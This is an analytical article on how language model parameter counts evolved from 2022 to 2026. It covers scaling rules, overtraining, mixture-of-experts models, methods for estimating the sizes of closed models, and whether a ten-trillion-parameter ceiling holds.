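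Well-funded developers also spent more, as projected. Meta used 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train LLaMA-65B and 3.8 × 10^25 to train Llama 3.1-405B, a 69-fold increase in 17 months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. The projected mechanism probably doesn't explain all of this spending, because much of the new hardware runs models for customers instead of training them, and companies would have had reason to buy it even without a sudden jump in model size.

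### What the closing says about the causes

The gap should have filled from above if competition with GPT-3 caused it, and from below if limits on memory or money did. The models that narrowed the gap after July 2022 had 55, 40, 34 and 27 billion parameters, in that order, while the lower edge stayed at 20 billion. This favors the competition explanation, although the evidence comes from only four models.

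The training data shows what had changed. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, and its last column applies the Chinchilla rule of thumb to each model's training compute.

| Model | Release | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Best size for the same compute (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 | 0.38 | 2 | 56 |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 | 0.40 | 3 | 55 |
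| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 | 1.4 | 22 | 68 |
| Falcon-40B | March 2023 | 40 | 1.0 | 25 | 45 |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 34 | 3.1 | 91 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 33 | 18 | 554 | 171 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 | 14 | 438 | 150 |

The first four models had fairly similar budgets, from 2.4 to 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. BLOOM and the Chinese model GLM-130B were more than twice as large as the rule recommends, while LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B were close to the recommended size. A budget that produced a model above the gap in the summer of 2022 produced one inside it the following spring, because developers trained their models on more text. They no longer needed a model larger than GPT-3 to outperform it.

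This supports the explanation that Villalobos and colleagues ranked first, but it supports a similar one equally well. A developer with GPT-3's budget who followed the older scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues would have built a model above the gap even without wanting to beat GPT-3. Both reasons for building such large models disappeared once Hoffmann and colleagues had corrected that law.

The last three models in the table are much smaller than the rule recommends. Their developers overtrained them, which means training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal so that it is cheaper to run. Yi-34B costs about half as much to run per token as the 71-billion-parameter model the rule recommends for the same training compute. Overtraining gives a worse model for the training compute, so it makes sense mainly for developers who care about inference costs. These costs therefore look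 more important than they did in 2022, at least as a reason for the sizes developers chose later.

Compression also lets larger models run in the same amount of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB. At 8 bits it takes 32 GB, which is all the memory on Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, and at 4 bits it takes 16 GB, which leaves room on the card for the calculation. This may be why so many recent models have about 30 billion parameters, much as EleutherAI's model had 20 billion when the group aimed to fit it on a single card without compression.

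Nvidia sized Nemotron-4 340B this way, to fit on one server with eight H100 chips at 8 bits per parameter, according to the model's abstract in *Compute-intensive models*, an Epoch AI table. At 16 bits the model would take up 680 GB, slightly more than the server's 640 GB of memory. This is good evidence that memory for inference can determine a model's size, but weaker evidence about the original gap, since in 2022 Epoch found little sign that large companies planned around inference.

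The training threshold explains the closing of the gap less well. Servers with 80 GB chips raised the threshold from 20 to about 40 billion parameters, but neither LLaMA-65B nor Falcon-40B fit under the new limit. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training LLaMA-65B takes 1,040 GB, far more than the 640 GB in such a server, and Falcon-40B needs all 640 GB before activations. Software for splitting models efficiently across servers had been public since 2021, so if the threshold had been the main obstacle, developers could have built mid-sized models two years earlier. Splitting the work still took engineering effort, and the Falcon team wrote its own code for it. The team used that code for models with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters, which is consistent with a one-time effort but not with the idea that this effort makes mid-sized models a bad choice.

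The Falcon models are also evidence against Jones's explanation that developers needed purpose-built machines to go beyond the gap. The Falcon team trained on up to 4,096 A100 chips rented from Amazon's cloud, where the links between servers were slower than a supercomputer's. Training Falcon-180B took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times as much as BLOOM, which BigScience had trained on a supercomputer.

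Unequal access to compute explains some of the timing. Companies and a well-funded institute filled the gap first, and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI followed with OLMo 2 32B in 2025. Training that model on up to 6 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much compute as BLOOM. Cheaper compute evidently let less wealthy developers train models of this size, but only after others had closed the gap.

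Chance also remains a possible explanation for the gap, because a gap that arose by luck would have closed too as developers released more models.

The causes are hard to separate further because the conditions changed together. Between early 2022 and the end of 2023, developers learned to train on more text, bought chips with more memory and adopted better software for splitting and compressing models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they also had many more users to serve. All of these changes make mid-sized models more attractive, and there is only one gap to study. Separating their effects would require developers who had gained one advantage without the others. The developers of BLOOM and GLM-130B come closest, since software for splitting models was already available when they trained on so little text. Both models ended up above the gap, as the competition and scaling-law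 explanations would predict.

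## Whether models kept growing, and the projected ceiling at ten trillion parameters

Villalobos and colleagues did not extend their growth rates to any future date. Over the 4.4 years from July 2022 to early December 2026, the rate for all models as a single trend, 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, would have made models about 9,000 times larger (10^(0.9 × 4.4)). The rate below the gap, 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, would have made them about 160 times larger. The trend above the gap was flat, so it implies no growth.

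A regression line runs through the middle of the data, so these factors apply to typical notable models, not the largest ones. The largest fully trained dense model by mid-2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Multiplying PaLM's size by these factors gives 85 trillion parameters at the slower rate and 5 quadrillion at the faster one. No developer has announced a model near either size.

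The paper predicted that "the overall trend will likely catch up in the next few years", because the models above the gap showed no growth. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a model with 20 billion parameters would reach GPT-3's 175 billion in just under two years, and a model with 1 billion would take four and a half. The overall trend should have nearly caught up by now.

The 35 open models that Nikolić (2026) used for testing in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* allow a rough check of the projection. Of these, 24 have at least 70 billion parameters, but 16 of the 24 are MoE models, which reach that size only in total parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for instance, uses 22 billion for each token. The 19 dense models have a median of 27 billion, and Nikolić left out open models below 8 billion, so the typical size is lower still. The projection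 therefore looks right for total parameters but wrong for dense models.

### The shrinkage after GPT-4

After GPT-4, the leading models at first got smaller. In December 2024 Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, far fewer than the estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI's models had previously grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3. If the leading models had kept growing at the pace set between GPT-3 and GPT-4, they would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024.

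Neither company had published a size, so he worked from price and speed. Chips must read the parameters in use from memory to produce each token, so a smaller model generates text faster and costs less on the same hardware. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens a second, and GPT-4o produced 100 to 150.

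Erdil then modeled the cost of running scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 an hour per chip. A model that could comfortably match GPT-4o's speed would be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters, though he warned that this figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens a second, and cost $15 per million tokens. A very efficient company might have broken even at that price with a model as large as GPT-4, so the lower estimate depends on Anthropic having charged well above its costs.

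Open models supported the general conclusion without any such assumption. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks.

The method has trouble with MoE models, because speed and price depend heavily on active parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens for its Kimi K3, according to Kimi (2026). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same price, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, seven times Erdil's estimate for Sonnet. Cheaper hardware explains only part of the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so it roughly doubled over the period.

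Erdil gave four reasons for the shrinkage:

- Demand for AI products exploded after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which made overtraining worthwhile. Companies also used distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one.
- The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues moved compute from parameters to data.
- Reasoning models write long intermediate text before they answer, so fast and cheap generation became more valuable.
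- Companies had begun to generate training data with other models, which let them put more compute into each training token without enlarging the new model.

He did not expect models to keep shrinking, because the change of scaling law could happen only once, demand would probably grow more slowly than it had just after GPT-4, and better chips would make larger models affordable. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and about a 60% chance that the largest sizes would then grow by less than a factor of 10 over the following three years.

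### Models above a trillion parameters

Open models provide the firmest evidence of renewed growth, because anyone can count the parameters in a published model. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion for each token, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Kimi K3, from July 2026, uses 104 billion parameters for each token, which it sends through 16 of its 896 expert modules, as *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports from the published configuration. K3 has 2.7 times as many total parameters as K2 and 3.2 times as many active ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November, seems to be the same size as K3, although the source for this, Hermes's *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (2026), is a blog post written by an AI.

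The French company Mistral grew its models more slowly. Mistral Large 3 had 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). Its successor, Large 4, has a trillion total parameters. Mistral trained it for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (October 2026). Franzen gives 49 billion active parameters, while Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) gives 52 billion. The two may be counting differently, since developers don't all define active parameters the same way.

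Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). That implies 3 trillion for the two earlier models. In April 2026 he said that xAI was training seven models at its Colossus 2 data center, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He didn't specify which would become Grok 5. He had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter, but it was still not out in early December.

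In the meantime xAI built smaller models, though the November announcement would have led a forecaster to expect larger ones. Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, and in July Musk put Grok 4.6 at 2 trillion, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026).

The flat trend comes closest to holding for the very largest models. The biggest model in the 2022 data had about 2 trillion parameters, and the biggest of the disclosed models above has about 3 trillion. Even a finished 10-trillion-parameter model would be only five times larger than the 2022 record, or growth of about 0.16 OOMs a year. Active parameter counts have fallen in some comparisons. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for every token, fewer than BLOOM in 2022, which used all 176 billion of its parameters.

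### Estimates for closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Li (2026) tried to infer them in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* from how many obscure facts each model can recall. A model can't work out the year a particular university opened the way it can work out the answer to a logic puzzle, so it has to store that fact in its parameters. Earlier research suggests that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

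Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. An easy one asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*, and a harder one asks when the National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Li then fitted a line to the results of open models with known sizes:

A = α log₁₀ N + β,

where A is the share of correct answers and N the number of parameters. Solving for N gives an estimate for a closed model:

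N = 10^((A − β)/α).

In the current version of the paper, α is 0.159, so a model ten times larger scores about 16 percentage points higher on the questions. When size is estimated from the score, five more points double the estimate.

The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two critics who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and got about 1.5 trillion. The paper's first version subtracted points for wrong answers, and Li's code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Raising these scores helped small models most, because they guess more and get more wrong. The average score rose from about −0.39 to about 0.05 for models below 1 billion parameters, but only from 0.51 to 0.57 for models above 500 billion. This flattened the fitted line of score against size, so a given lead in score translated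 into a much larger lead in size. The critics also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers, such as questions about researchers who share a name.

Benjamin and Lawrence don't believe their own figure either. They offer it as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices. They also found that the correct error bars were nearly twice as wide as those Li reported, but they accept the basic relationship between size and factual knowledge.

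Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even this interval may be too narrow, since only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 declining to answer more often, and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

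Grok is a rare case where the estimates can be checked against a disclosed size. Li estimates 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4. Both are about a third below the 3 trillion implied by Musk's statement, but that figure is well within the estimates' intervals.

Nikolić instead estimated size from how accurately a model continues famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. This method gives only a minimum size. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 433 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o at 111 billion or more, which is compatible with Erdil's 200 billion. But for the 16 open MoE models, the minimum ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, so the method can't rule out that a closed model has several trillion parameters.

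| Model | Year | Total parameters (trillions) | Active parameters (billions) | Basis for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 | unknown | Unconfirmed estimate |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.2 | unknown | Estimate from price and speed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.4 | unknown | Estimate from price and speed |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 2025 | 3 | unknown | Implied by Musk's statement |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 | 33 | Disclosed |
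| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 0.68 | 41 | Disclosed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 4.7 (1.5 to 15.1) | unknown | Estimate from fact recall |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 3.5 (1.1 to 11.2) | unknown | Estimate from fact recall |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 | 104 | Disclosed |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1.0 | 49 | Disclosed |

Erdil's first forecast, that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4, was probably right. Li estimates that GPT-5 has 2.0 trillion parameters and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 3.0 trillion, and Grok 3 is also larger than GPT-4, going by Musk's statement. Claude Opus 4.1 is the exception, at about 850 billion. But nobody outside the companies can be sure, because all three of Li's intervals include 1.8 trillion, the figure given for GPT-4, which OpenAI never confirmed.

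The second forecast runs until about 2028. Tenfold growth from that generation's 2 to 3 trillion parameters would mean models with 20 to 30 trillion. The largest model Musk has mentioned has 10 trillion, so Erdil's forecast is holding so far. Erdil also guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters would beat much larger ones by reasoning for longer. He estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost about $3,000 per million tokens of output, approaching the cost of hiring a person for the task.

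### Training compute grew much faster

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, compute grows about 1,200-fold in 4.4 years, a period in which the largest models grew at most fivefold.

Some of this difference follows from the compute-optimal rule, under which training compute grows with the square of model size. If compute grows fivefold in a year, the optimal model size grows by a factor of only √5, or about 2.2. That is 0.35 OOMs a year, slower than either growth rate that Villalobos and colleagues found. To keep up 0.9 OOMs a year under this rule, developers would have had to increase training compute about 63-fold every year.

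Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, shows what the rule gives for an actual model. The best dense size for that budget is

N = √(3.8 × 10^25 / 120) ≈ 5.6 × 10^11,

or about 560 billion parameters. Meta chose 405 billion and trained on about 39 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Its budget was about 66 times Gopher's, but its model was less than half again as large as Gopher's 280 billion, because DeepMind had built Gopher much too large by this rule and Meta built Llama somewhat too small.

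### The ten-trillion claim

Villalobos and colleagues wrote that training dense language models beyond 10 trillion parameters would probably require memory outside the graphics chips, bigger supercomputers, or communication between several supercomputers. They started from Nvidia's speed test, in which 3,072 chips trained a model with a trillion parameters. Summit, then the world's fourth-fastest supercomputer, has 27,648 chips, nine times as many, so it could proportionally train a model with 9 trillion parameters. They presented this as a case where hardware might limit model size rather than compute. They set no date, and a bigger supercomputer was one of their ways past the limit, so "ceiling" is a little strong.

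The number of chips is a poor guide to the memory required. Nvidia's 3,072 chips had 80 GB each, or 246 TB altogether. A trillion-parameter model takes 16 TB at 16 bytes per parameter, so the machine had about 15 times the minimum. Nvidia used that many chips to make training faster.

Training a model with 10 trillion parameters takes 160 TB of memory for the parameters and the data used to adjust them. Summit has 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, a model that came with either 16 or 32 GB of memory. Even with 16 GB each, the chips have 442 TB in total, so the 160 TB would have fit. Activations would have taken up some of the remainder.

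Compute was a tighter limit than memory, at least for a developer who followed the compute-optimal rule. Under that rule, training a model with ten trillion parameters takes 200 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. A V100 performs at most 125 trillion operations a second, so all of Summit at full speed would have needed about 110 years. With only 300 billion tokens, the amount that GPT-3 and its early rivals used, it would have needed about 60 days. The paper's concern about memory therefore made more sense under the older rule of Kaplan and colleagues.

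Memory is even less of an obstacle now. About 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 80 GB each, could hold the 160 TB. Mistral's 4,000 newer chips have more than four times that much memory, and Mistral is far from the richest developer. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Running at 40% of peak speed, it would still need seven to eight months to train a compute-optimal dense model with 10 trillion parameters. The developer would also need about 13 times as much training data as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B.

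Nobody appears to have tried to train a dense model with ten trillion parameters. The largest dense models in Nikolić's tests have 405 billion, fewer than PaLM had in 2022. Developers who want more parameters now build mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Kimi K3, for example, processes a token with about a 27th of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same total size would need.

The paper had good reason to limit its claim to dense models, since its reference list includes Alibaba's M6-10T, an MoE model from October 2021 with 10 trillion parameters. An MoE model needs memory for all its parameters during training, including those it isn't using for a given token, so xAI's 10-trillion-parameter model would need the same 160 TB under the usual setup. If it is an MoE model, finishing it would confirm that memory is no longer a barrier at that size, but wouldn't show that anyone can afford to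 train a dense one.
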